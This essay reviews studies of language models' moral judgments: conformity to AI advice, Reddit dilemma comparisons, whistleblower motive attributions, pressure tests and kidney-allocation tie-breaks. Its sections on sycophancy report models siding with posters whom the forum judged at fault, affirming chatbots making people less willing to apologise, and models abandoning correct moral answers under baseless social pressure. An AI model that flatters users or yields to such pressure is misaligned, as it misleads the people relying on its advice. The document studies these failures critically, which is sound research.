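Venerina and colleagues used an index on which a lower score means more conformity. The human majority scored 1.12, the AI that gave reasons 1.23 and the AI that gave none 1.56. The first two scores didn't differ significantly, so the researchers conclude that the AI that gave reasons was about as influential as the human majority.

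That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because with about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also describe their index confusingly, since they took its baseline from the people who answered alone, yet count closeness to that baseline as conformity. The finding that reasons strengthened the AI's influence is more secure, but it is only a difference between the two AI groups.

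Participants answered each question aloud and on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6% when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. People evidently told the crowd what it wanted to hear while keeping their own opinions, but had no such motive with a machine. One participant said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

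Venerina and colleagues infer that the people who heard the AI's reasons genuinely changed their minds, and that such changes may last longer than conformity to a group. The first inference is reasonable, because people who write in private what they said in public probably believe it, at least for the moment. The second is a guess, because nobody asked the participants again a week later.

The two research teams seem to disagree about whether reasons matter. In Landes and colleagues' third experiment, good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, while Venerina and colleagues found that reasons helped. The results may differ because the teams tested different verdicts. If a machine tells you to keep your promise to your uncle, or to take the extra $100, you can supply the argument yourself. If it recommends something most people think is wrong, you will want to hear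 why, and a sentence of philosophy might then make a big difference.

### Whether approval tracks good reasoning

Landes and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that people deferred to the machine, but they found limits to this deference. People seemed to become harder to persuade when the machine gave patently absurd reasons for its recommendation. So people do read the reasons, but apparently only to check that nothing is badly wrong with them. An argument that passes this check persuades people about as well as a much better one.

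This suggests a limited use for moral Turing tests. Readers are good at noticing nonsense, so if they dislike a machine's reasoning, that is a warning worth taking seriously. Their approval shows that the reasoning reads well and contains no obvious nonsense, but it can't show moral competence, which depends on whether the machine noticed what matters most in the case. The published version of Aharoni and colleagues' paper, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, makes a similar point by comparing such machines to psychopaths, whose moral judgments can also sound normal.

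Advice can also influence people who think poorly of it. In the first of Landes and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the generous advice at 78.9 out of 100 and the selfish advice at 39.2. In the second, the selfish advice shifted people's answers by 22.2 points, while the generous advice shifted them by 14.8. This may be because most people started out near the generous end and had further to move toward the selfish end.

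GPT-4o wrote both sides of every dilemma, and people moved towards whichever side they happened to read. The same model could write a nurse one fluent paragraph for respecting the widow's refusal of lunch and another for overriding it, so the nurse's approval of either would mean more if she had read both.

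## Reddit disputes and a whistleblowing doctor: comparing reasons as well as verdicts

Readers' approval is an uncertain guide to a machine's moral reasoning, partly because style affects how good an answer seems. Researchers can instead compare the machine's answers directly with people's. The simplest way is to check whether its verdict matches the majority's, but this is a weak test because a machine can pass even if its answer doesn't reflect how many people disagree, or if hardly anyone shares the reasons it gives.

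### The gap between a crowd and a machine

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared ten language models with commenters on "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that also supplied some of Delphi's situations. Commenters give a verdict and their reasons on each post, such as one about refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school. The researchers used 1,618 of these dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. They classed each judgment as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and had each model judge each dilemma as many times as people had.

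They measured distribution match by the gap between the two shares answering "acceptable":

gap = |share of people − share of the model's answers|

Suppose 60% of people find the refusal acceptable and the model rates it acceptable every time. The majority verdicts match, but the gap is |0.60 − 1.00| = 0.40. If instead 55% of people find it acceptable and the model rates it acceptable 45% of the time, the gap is only 0.10, even though the majority verdicts differ.

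The best single models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of about 0.25. A panel that drew its answers from several models did slightly better, at 0.22. Models came close to people when at least 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters split almost evenly, the gap for OpenAI's models rose to about 0.34, because even the best models often kept giving the same answer. Models are similarly decisive when they choose between kidney patients.

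The average of 0.25 is hard to interpret by itself. The dataset has nearly equal numbers of dilemmas at five levels of agreement, from an even split to unanimity, so a machine that always gave the majority's verdict and one that tossed a coin would both have an average gap of about 0.25. The coin would match people closely on the evenly split dilemmas and badly on the near-unanimous ones, while the models did the reverse. The results for each level of agreement are therefore more useful than the average. They also show that matching the distribution of human verdicts is a limited goal, because a coin would do better than the models on the most divisive dilemmas even though its random verdicts would be useless as moral advice.

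Russo and colleagues shrank the gap by giving the model different values each time it answered. They counted how often commenters mentioned each value in disputes on a similar topic, then drew sets of values at random, with common values more likely to come up, and told the model to judge by them. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.24 to 0.11 on 300 new dilemmas.

This makes the model better at imitating a crowd, but someone who asks for advice usually gets only one answer. So the researchers merged several sets of values into a single reply and had 100 people compare such replies with ordinary ones. People thought the merged replies reflected more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 out of 7), but preferred them only 51.6% of the time.

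### Who the commenters are

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) report in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* that Reddit users are mostly young and are more likely than the general public to be male, educated, and liberal or libertarian. They assume that the forum's members are similar. Russo and colleagues add that the forum is in English and probably reflects Western, Anglo-American norms. Its commenters are a poor sample of people in general, and probably an even poorer sample of hospital patients.

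Commenters also hear only one side of each quarrel. People who feel wronged are probably more likely to post than people who have done something plainly terrible, which may be why commenters find most posters not at fault. A model that matched the forum perfectly would therefore reproduce a particular group's reactions to one person's account.

Russo and colleagues told models to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender, but the gap was still 0.27 to 0.29. This suggests the models weren't simply giving the answers of a different age group or gender. It may also mean that a line about someone's age isn't enough to make a model answer like that person.

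### Agreeing for different reasons

Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave 10,826 posts from the same forum to seven models, all since replaced. The models could choose any of the forum's five verdicts, which include "everyone sucks here" and a request for more information. Reddit's verdict on a post is the one in the highest-scoring comment. The table shows the two most common verdicts for Reddit and four of the models. The last column measures agreement on individual posts, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and a negative number is systematic disagreement.

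| Who judged | "Not the asshole" | "You're the asshole" | Agreement with Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 76.4% | 17.0% | |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 12.7% | 0.34 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 1.0% | 79.2% | −0.29 |

GPT-4 cleared posters about as often as Reddit did, but it often cleared different ones. Two judges who each said "not the asshole" three times in four would agree on more than half of the posts by chance, so a score of 0.34 isn't impressive. GPT-4's agreement with itself on a second run was 0.85, so randomness in its answers explains little of the disagreement.

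One post shows that a matching verdict can mean little. An 18-year-old with social anxiety asked her sibling to buy her emergency contraception from a shop where staff had to unlock it. The sibling refused, thinking she should face her fears. The top Reddit comment called this "dangerously stupid", because you might teach that lesson over coffee but not when your sister could end up pregnant.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also blamed the sibling, so a count of matching verdicts would mark both as correct. But their reason was that the sibling should have shown more empathy for her anxiety, which would apply whatever she had wanted. Neither mentioned the risk of pregnancy. Llama 2's agreement means even less, because it blamed nearly four in five posters. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose this post partly because the models disagreed about it, so it isn't typical.

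Russo and colleagues compared reasons on a larger scale. They used software to pick out the values mentioned in people's and models' explanations, then sorted 3,783 different expressions into 60 values, such as honesty and child welfare. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy came first on both, but it accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People more often mentioned values like inclusivity, convenience and communication.

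Part of this difference comes from comparing a few models with thousands of people, each of whom may care about only a few things. The difference also looks smaller within single dilemmas. On a scale where 0 means every explanation mentions the same value and 1 means all values come up equally often, people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. Still, someone who asks several models about a family quarrel may hear about autonomy from all of them and mistake this for independent confirmation.

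### The whistleblowing doctor

A moral judgment often depends on what we think somebody was trying to do. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested whether models that judge a person's character as people do also infer the same motives. In their scenario, a doctor learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People in an earlier study had used a six-point scale to rate the doctor's character and four possible motives: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and hostility towards a colleague.

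Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five models from 2024 and 2025. They told the models to answer as people with the same ages, genders and student status as the human participants. The table shows how much the average rating changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
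| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Wish to help | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People and models both rated a doctor who reported the fraud more favorably than one who stayed silent. People saw the whistleblower as no more motivated to help others, and as somewhat more likely to want to harm a colleague. Every model rated the whistleblower as more motivated to help. Even Llama's increase of 0.65 was outside the margin of error for people (−0.50 to 0.48). Only Gemini came close to matching people's increased suspicion of hostility.

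People who suspected a hostile motive tended to think worse of the doctor's character, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. These are only correlations between ratings given at the same time, so they don't show how people or models reached their judgments. Many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can make links between ratings look weaker than they are.

An ordinary comparison would not have revealed any of this. Across the four versions of the story, the models' average character ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the 125 people in the table's human sample. But a correlation based on four averages can be high even when a model's ratings fail to reflect something important. Llama's correlation was 0.92 even though it gave almost identical ratings to a doctor who stayed silent (4.09) and one who went to a newspaper (4.08).

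The models' task was to answer as people would, and they didn't. A real doctor who asked one of them how colleagues would react if she reported wrongdoing might expect more goodwill than she would get. The models aren't necessarily wrong about the doctor in the study, who is fictional and has no real motives to discover, and people may be too cynical about whistleblowers.

Models can also agree with people about a case and then react differently when its details change. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, breaks a moral rule. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly or made the victims the decision-maker's relatives. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage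 points.

In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the scenarios, family ties had the largest effect (12.2 points) and spelling out the benefits had the smallest (8.3), whereas spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models. The models that agreed most with people on the original dilemmas didn't reliably shift their answers as people did. The survey was small, so the ranking of the three effects among people is uncertain, but the results give little reason to assume that a model that matches people on one version of a case will match them on another.

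### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is a particular problem in moral advice because the user is usually a party to the dispute. A sycophantic reply can also contradict the user. Someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" may be told that they did what was right for them, which is probably what they hoped to hear.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault.

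That figure alone doesn't prove flattery. The researchers used only posts that the forum had condemned, so any disagreement with the forum counted as support for the poster. To show flattery, you also need posts where the forum backed the poster. Russo and colleagues made that comparison, using a measure on which 0 means that the models' answers had the same spread as people's. The models scored 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters supported the poster, and over 0.35 when more than 90% condemned the poster. They were therefore much less likely to agree with a large majority against the poster than with one in the poster's favour.

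The difference nearly disappeared (0.12 versus 0.14) after Russo and colleagues had another model retell the posts as neutral accounts. They used these retellings for their main results, so the gaps they report probably understate how far models differ from people when a user tells the story in the first person. Users might get franker advice by describing a quarrel as if it involved two strangers.

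In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed posters more often than Reddit users did, so not every model flatters them. But the models were asked to give one of the forum's verdicts, which may have made them blunter than they would be in an ordinary chat.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or didn't. After eight rounds, people with the affirming chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people with the other chatbot did. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. The affirming chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

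Nobody knows who was right in those conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The study also compared the two chatbots only with each other, so part of the difference could come from the less agreeable one making people doubt themselves. A second experiment addressed the first problem by using written disputes in which the forum had judged one person to be wrong. The 804 participants imagined being that person, and affirming replies had an even larger effect, of about 2 points, on how right they felt.

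In both experiments, people rated the affirming replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. So training models on users' ratings of advice tends to reward flattery, as does selecting them for perceived empathy.

### Changing the verdict under pressure

We want a care robot to reconsider if it wrongly decides to tell the widow's family that she refused lunch and a nurse objects. But if it rightly decides to keep the matter private, we want it to hold firm even when a relative insists that everybody would tell. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tests whether models can reconsider wrong verdicts and still keep right ones when challenged.

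They gave nine models, including GPT-4o, questions with two possible answers, some about facts and some about morality. They then asked again, adding a claim that experts or most people favoured one of the answers, without giving any argument for it. Their measure compares helpful changes with harmful ones:

A = share of wrong answers corrected ÷ share of right answers abandoned

If A is well above 1, the model changes wrong answers much more often than right ones, and if A is about 1, it changes both equally often. On factual questions, GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its wrong answers and changed 6.4% of its right ones, so A was about 3.3. On moral questions, the figures were 15.3% and 13.1%, so A was about 1.2. Across the nine models, A averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones.

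Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good pressure from bad in moral matters. A simpler explanation is that the models' answers had no connection to the answer key. Before any pressure, the models got only 50.3% of the moral questions right on average, which is what guessing would produce. If a model's right and wrong answers differ only by luck, you would expect it to abandon both equally often under pressure.

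The researchers tried to rule out such explanations by looking only at high-confidence answers and at questions on which at least seven of the nine models agreed. Models still gave in to misleading pressure more often on moral questions than on factual ones. But a confident answer, or one that seven models share, can still differ from the answer key. A fairer test would use moral questions that the models usually get right without pressure.

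The experiment shows that models change moral answers for poor reasons. Under misleading pressure, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2% of its correct moral answers, while the large Llama 3.1 abandoned 10.4%. Telling the models to ignore other people's opinions roughly halved the rates of both helpful and harmful changes. Asking them to reason before answering raised both rates from about 37% to 51%.

Kim and Flanigan also read 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model gave in to misleading pressure. On factual questions, the model reached the correct answer in its reasoning about a third of the time, but then gave the wrong one. On moral questions, the reasoning itself usually went wrong and didn't reach a correct conclusion. A nurse who read such reasoning might find an argument for the relative's view without knowing that the relative's insistence had produced it.

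Verdicts sometimes change without any pressure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva returned to the Reddit forum in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) and reworded its posts. Replacing "AITA", the forum's abbreviation for its own name, with "Am I at fault" changed 21.3% of verdicts. The two phrases don't mean exactly the same thing, so a few changes might be reasonable, but probably not changes to a fifth of the verdicts.

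### Performance and competence

All these results bear on the difference between moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, drew this distinction in *Nature* in 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they adapted it from the linguist Noam Chomsky. For Chomsky, competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is how they use that knowledge.

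Competence in this sense matters even if we judge people by performance too, as Gerdes and Øhrstrøm argued about generosity, because it affects what a machine does in cases nobody has tried yet. Tests could therefore detect it. A robot that keeps the widow's refusal private because she asked it to will probably do the same for the next patient who asks, but one that does so because the word "widow" usually goes with gentle answers may not.

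"Competence" can also mean more than this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that current language models lack competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Haas and colleagues' version doesn't require a machine to care about anyone, which makes it easier to test.

Their paper describes several obstacles to testing it. One is that models have read most of the internet, including the standard dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them, so a model may be repeating a good answer rather than working one out. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem. Haas and colleagues want questions that models can't have seen, designed so that guessing the expected answer doesn't work.

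Another obstacle is separating the many details that can matter morally from the many that can't. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed the philosopher Joshua May, one of the paper's co-authors, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict for the party and ignore the day. May doesn't think current systems are competent in this sense, but says future ones might be.

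Moral views also differ between cultures, and Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can remove that problem. They suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

### What most evaluations measure

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 studies from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' moral abilities. The table shows how many included each feature.

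| What the study did | Number of studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated the model's verdicts | 68 | 99% |
| Compared them with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
| Asked for a justification | 33 | 48% |
| Judged the quality of the reasoning | 27 | 39% |
| Tested how the model weighed relevant features | 23 | 33% |
| Tested whether the model knew it needed more information | 3 | 4% |

Snoswell and colleagues mainly object that researchers nearly always give models cases in which the relevant facts have already been picked out. If a question mentions that a patient is lucid and grieving and has asked for privacy, its writer has already done most of the moral reasoning. Only one of the 69 studies made a model find the relevant facts in a stream of raw information. In one experiment, six leading models generally did better than people with no special training on the usual kind of case, but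 when researchers mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than such people.

The survey also criticises the use of a single correct answer. Reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, and combining their answers can produce nonsense, as the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed. Suppose three nurses agree that a robot should respect a refusal only if the patient is lucid and knows the risks. They disagree about one patient:

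| | Is she lucid? | Does she know the risks? | Respect her refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse B | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each nurse's answers are consistent. A machine that matched the majority on every question would classify the patient as lucid and informed but still override her refusal, contradicting a rule that all three nurses accept.

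Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should stay within the range that reasonable people accept, and it should treat similar cases alike, justify its verdicts, and make only understandable mistakes. For hard cases, this seems better than an answer key, although somebody still has to decide which views count as reasonable, and a panel of like-minded experts could accept too narrow a range.

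Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want tests of whether a model can apply moral principles correctly. They point out that this is independent of matching public opinion. A model could reproduce the seventy-thirty split over the refused lunch without offering a valid argument, or argue validly from a principle that most people reject. Even people who care about harm can disagree about how to act on it. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while a follower of Kant refuses to use one person merely as a means, however much good it would do. Kierans and colleagues found no existing test that met all their criteria, partly because researchers have no shared record of what each moral theory implies in particular cases.

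### What a better test would look like

These proposals fit together fairly well, and a hospital could use them to test a care robot. The hospital could start by giving the robot a full day's ward records instead of a summary of the widow's case. The note about her talk with the doctor would be among the medication times and laundry requests. A competent robot would find the note without being prompted or, if the note were missing, ask whether anyone had explained the risks to her.

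The hospital could then change one detail at a time. The robot's verdict should probably change if the widow is confused instead of lucid, but it shouldn't change if she refuses lunch on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. The hospital could also tell the story from the daughter's side, to see whether the robot agrees with whoever is speaking. A nurse could object to the verdict, once with a good argument and once by claiming only that everyone disagrees, to check that only the argument sways the robot.

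The robot's stated reasons need a separate check, because a model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its verdict. None of the 69 studies in Snoswell and colleagues' survey tested for this. One simple method would be to remove whatever fact the robot cites. If it says it kept the refusal private because the widow asked it to, the hospital can run the case again without her request. If the robot gives the same verdict with a new reason, her request probably didn't decide it.

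## Who should get the kidney, and whose moral views should decide

Some people with failing kidneys have a friend or relative who is willing to donate a kidney but isn't a medical match. A kidney exchange arranges swaps between such pairs, so each donor's kidney goes to another pair's patient. Finding the largest set of swaps is too hard for people, so several countries use computer programs. Sometimes two sets are equally large but save different patients, and the program has to pick one.

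In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried using ordinary people's moral views to break these ties.

### From survey answers to a tie-break

The researchers first asked 100 online workers which features of a patient a kidney policy morally ought to consider, and which it ought not to. Age was the most common suggestion, with 80 responses for and 10 against. Health problems linked to behaviour, such as drug use, came next (53 for, 5 against), followed by unrelated illnesses such as cancer (44 for, 9 against). The researchers admit that age probably came up more often because the question mentioned it as an example. They kept only these three features, dropping others such as whether the patient had dependants.

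They then invented eight patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or was otherwise healthy. Another 289 people each chose between the two patients in all 28 possible pairs.

To turn these choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players. It gives each patient a score, p, and picks the scores that best predict people's choices:

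chance of choosing A over B = p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B))

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored highest, at 1. A healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scored 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored 0.070. The model therefore predicts that people would choose the younger of those two about 60% of the time (0.103 ÷ 0.173). The 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003.

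The adapted program first works out the largest number of transplants it can arrange that day. It then uses the scores only to choose among sets of transplants of that size. The researchers imposed this limit because they had not asked participants whether saving one favoured patient was worth losing two others.

They tested the program by simulating five years of daily matching 20 times. The original program and the adapted one both matched about 62% of pairs. The original treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the adapted one matched the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Nearly all of the change was among pairs who are hard to match because of their blood types, such as those with a type O patient.

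The researchers also replaced the scores with almost equal ones (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) in the same order, and the results barely changed. Engineers therefore need only a ranking, which is convenient for them but less reassuring for patients, because a group that people rank slightly lower can lose about as many ties as one they rank far lower.

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They say patients, donors, surgeons and others would have to help set them.

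### How language models choose between the patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of choice to nine language models from 2024 and 2025 and compared their answers with people's answers in earlier studies. Hadi Hosseini of Penn State led the research, and the team presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026, according to the university news article *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026).

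In one experiment, the models repeatedly answered 14 questions about patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. When only age or only drinking differed, the models nearly always made the same choice as most people, who favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models matched people less reliably on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependants, the opposite of what people did.

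People went against the most common human answer 17.31% of the time. The models departed from their own most common answers far less often, from 0.24% of the time for Llama 3.3 to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. As in the Moral Machine experiments, this compares one model with a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one model over and over, so patients would face that model's spread of answers. That is true, but a hospital might reasonably want consistent answers, and that consistency is a problem if the answers regularly differ from people's.

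To check this, the researchers gave the models the eight patients from Freedman and colleagues. The table shows what percentage of their comparisons each patient won.

| Patient | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer | 77 | 83 | 74 | 85 | 85 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 63 | 60 | 57 | 68 | 43 |
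| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56 | 58 | 72 | 47 | 68 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer | 44 | 42 | 29 | 54 | 34 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer | 36 | 41 | 43 | 31 | 51 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 24 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

People and the models favoured the same two patients most and the same two least. For the patients in between, people gave somewhat more weight to age than to drinking, and GPT-4o did the reverse. DeepSeek-V3 ranked every young patient above every old one, while Llama 3.3 ranked every light drinker above every heavy one. In these two models' rankings, the second feature mattered only between patients who matched on the first. People were more willing to trade one feature off against another.

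However, the models' priorities were not very stable. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, without the model's earlier answers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age strictly first. So it seems safe to say that one feature tends to dominate these models' choices, but not that it is always the same feature for a given model.

The researchers also used cases from Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. The models matched people on the easy cases, where over 90% of people agreed. On the contested cases, most models often chose the patient most people had not chosen. They gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work, while people cared more about waiting time and obesity. But some of the human majorities were small. In three of Boerstler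 and colleagues' contested cases, they were 53%, 63% and 72%, and a model that goes against a 53% majority still agrees with almost half of people.

Finally, the researchers offered the models a third option, to flip a coin. In a pilot study reported in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), people chose this option in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. The models hardly ever did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which flipped the coin most often, did so much less than people. Rewording the third option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference for most models. At the maximum randomness setting, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always flipped the coin, but they also wrote a lot of gibberish.

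Hosseini told Fetzer that people may hesitate because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. If so, a machine that never hesitates isn't necessarily worse, since somebody has to get the kidney. But a doctor could wrongly take its lack of hesitation as a sign that the case is clear.

Extra training helped up to a point. The researchers trained four small models on 30 choices by each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more choices by each person. The best model, Qwen 3, went from predicting 58.0% of these choices correctly to 76.7%. A decision tree, a much simpler program that works like a flowchart, got 77.6% after learning from the same data. When people could flip a coin instead of choosing, the trained models began to predict coin flips, but more than 60% of the flips they predicted were in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed more than 75% of the flips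 people did make.

### Whose views, how measured, how combined

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that engineers can't avoid moral controversy by building a machine that follows society's views, because society has no single view to follow. Somebody first has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Baum calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation. The machine can't make these decisions itself, since they determine how it would find an answer.

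Freedman and colleagues used the moral views of online workers, but not of anyone waiting for a kidney. Few surveys include children either, although about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Baum also asks whether the views of future generations and animals should count, though neither can answer a survey.

Even a trivial change to a questionnaire can affect the results. McElfresh and colleagues had 60 people choose between two patients in each of 15 cases, and 83% of their votes went to the more popular patient. Another 62 people could also flip a coin. In this group, the more popular patients got 89% of the votes if coin flips are ignored, and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. Neither figure matches the 83% from the first group, so a coin flip doesn't simply mean that someone finds the patients equal. In a close contest, the choice between these methods could decide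 who wins.

People also change their minds. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and answers to contested cases changed about 10–18% of the time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found changes of 6–20% among 404 people. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients over the sessions, while others seemed to waver at random. Keswani and colleagues ask which answer a machine should follow. The later one seems better if the person has thought about it more, but not if they were just tired that day, and researchers can't tell these cases apart if they ask only once.

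Aggregation can reverse the result even if everyone's views are known and fixed. Suppose a hospital surveys 700 healthy people and 300 people with kidney disease about a rule that gives priority to whoever has waited longest. The rule has the support of 40% of the healthy group and 70% of the patients. If the hospital pools all the answers, support is

(0.40 × 700 + 0.70 × 300) ÷ 1,000 = 49%

If it gives each group equal weight, support is

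(0.40 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 55%

The rule narrowly fails by one method and passes by the other, even though people's views are the same in both cases. Pooling treats every person equally. Weighting the groups equally stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one every time, which is roughly why each American state has two senators whatever its population. Both methods are reasonable, but the hospital has to choose one.

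With three options, the majority's preferences may be inconsistent. Suppose one voter ranks three patients A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever patient gets the kidney, most voters would rather have given it to someone else. Baum notes that asking how strongly people feel could resolve this, but then somebody has to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

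Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish combining people's views from combining moral considerations. The kidney scores involve both, because each participant weighs age against drinking and the program then averages across participants. A low score could mean that most people see a weak claim to the kidney, or that they disagree sharply about a strong one.

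### The general public

The usual argument for asking the public is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Programmers have no special right to decide whose life a machine saves, and a vote gives their opinions no more weight than anyone else's. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues showed that such a vote could be held quickly. They used choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine players to build a model of each player's preferences. When a driverless car faced a new dilemma, the system would in effect hold a vote using these modelled preferences, without having to poll anyone.

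But the public may be prejudiced or poorly informed, as critics of Delphi's crowd labels also pointed out. Freedman and colleagues address this by showing participants only the features that most people think relevant. Their patient descriptions left out race, so the program couldn't learn racial preferences directly. This helps more with prejudices that people disown than with those most people are happy to defend, and a permitted feature such as drinking could still serve as a proxy for an excluded one.

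Public opinion can also be manipulated. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that people could influence a machine by influencing the society whose values it follows. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2016, when a vocal minority taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users, to repeat obscenities. Giving each person one vote would have limited that minority's power, but it wouldn't stop an advertising campaign from changing how people vote.

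### People with a stake or with experience

We could instead give more weight to the views of the people a decision affects, partly because they know things that others don't. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Jason Riis, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked dialysis patients about their mood several times a day for a week. The patients were about as happy as healthy people of similar backgrounds, but healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much gloomier than it was. Someone with that false belief may misjudge how urgently a patient needs a transplant.

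There are workable ways to combine different people's moral views. In *WeBuildAI*, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) helped a Pittsburgh charity that redistributes surplus food. Donors, volunteers, staff and the organisations that receive the food each built a model of how to share out deliveries, and each model's output counted as a vote.

People with a stake in the decision aren't neutral. A 70-year-old on the waiting list has a stronger reason than a 30-year-old to oppose a rule that favours the young. If the list contains more old people than young, asking patients may just produce a rule that suits the old. It is also unclear whose experience counts. Freedman and colleagues note that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much a patient's small children should matter.

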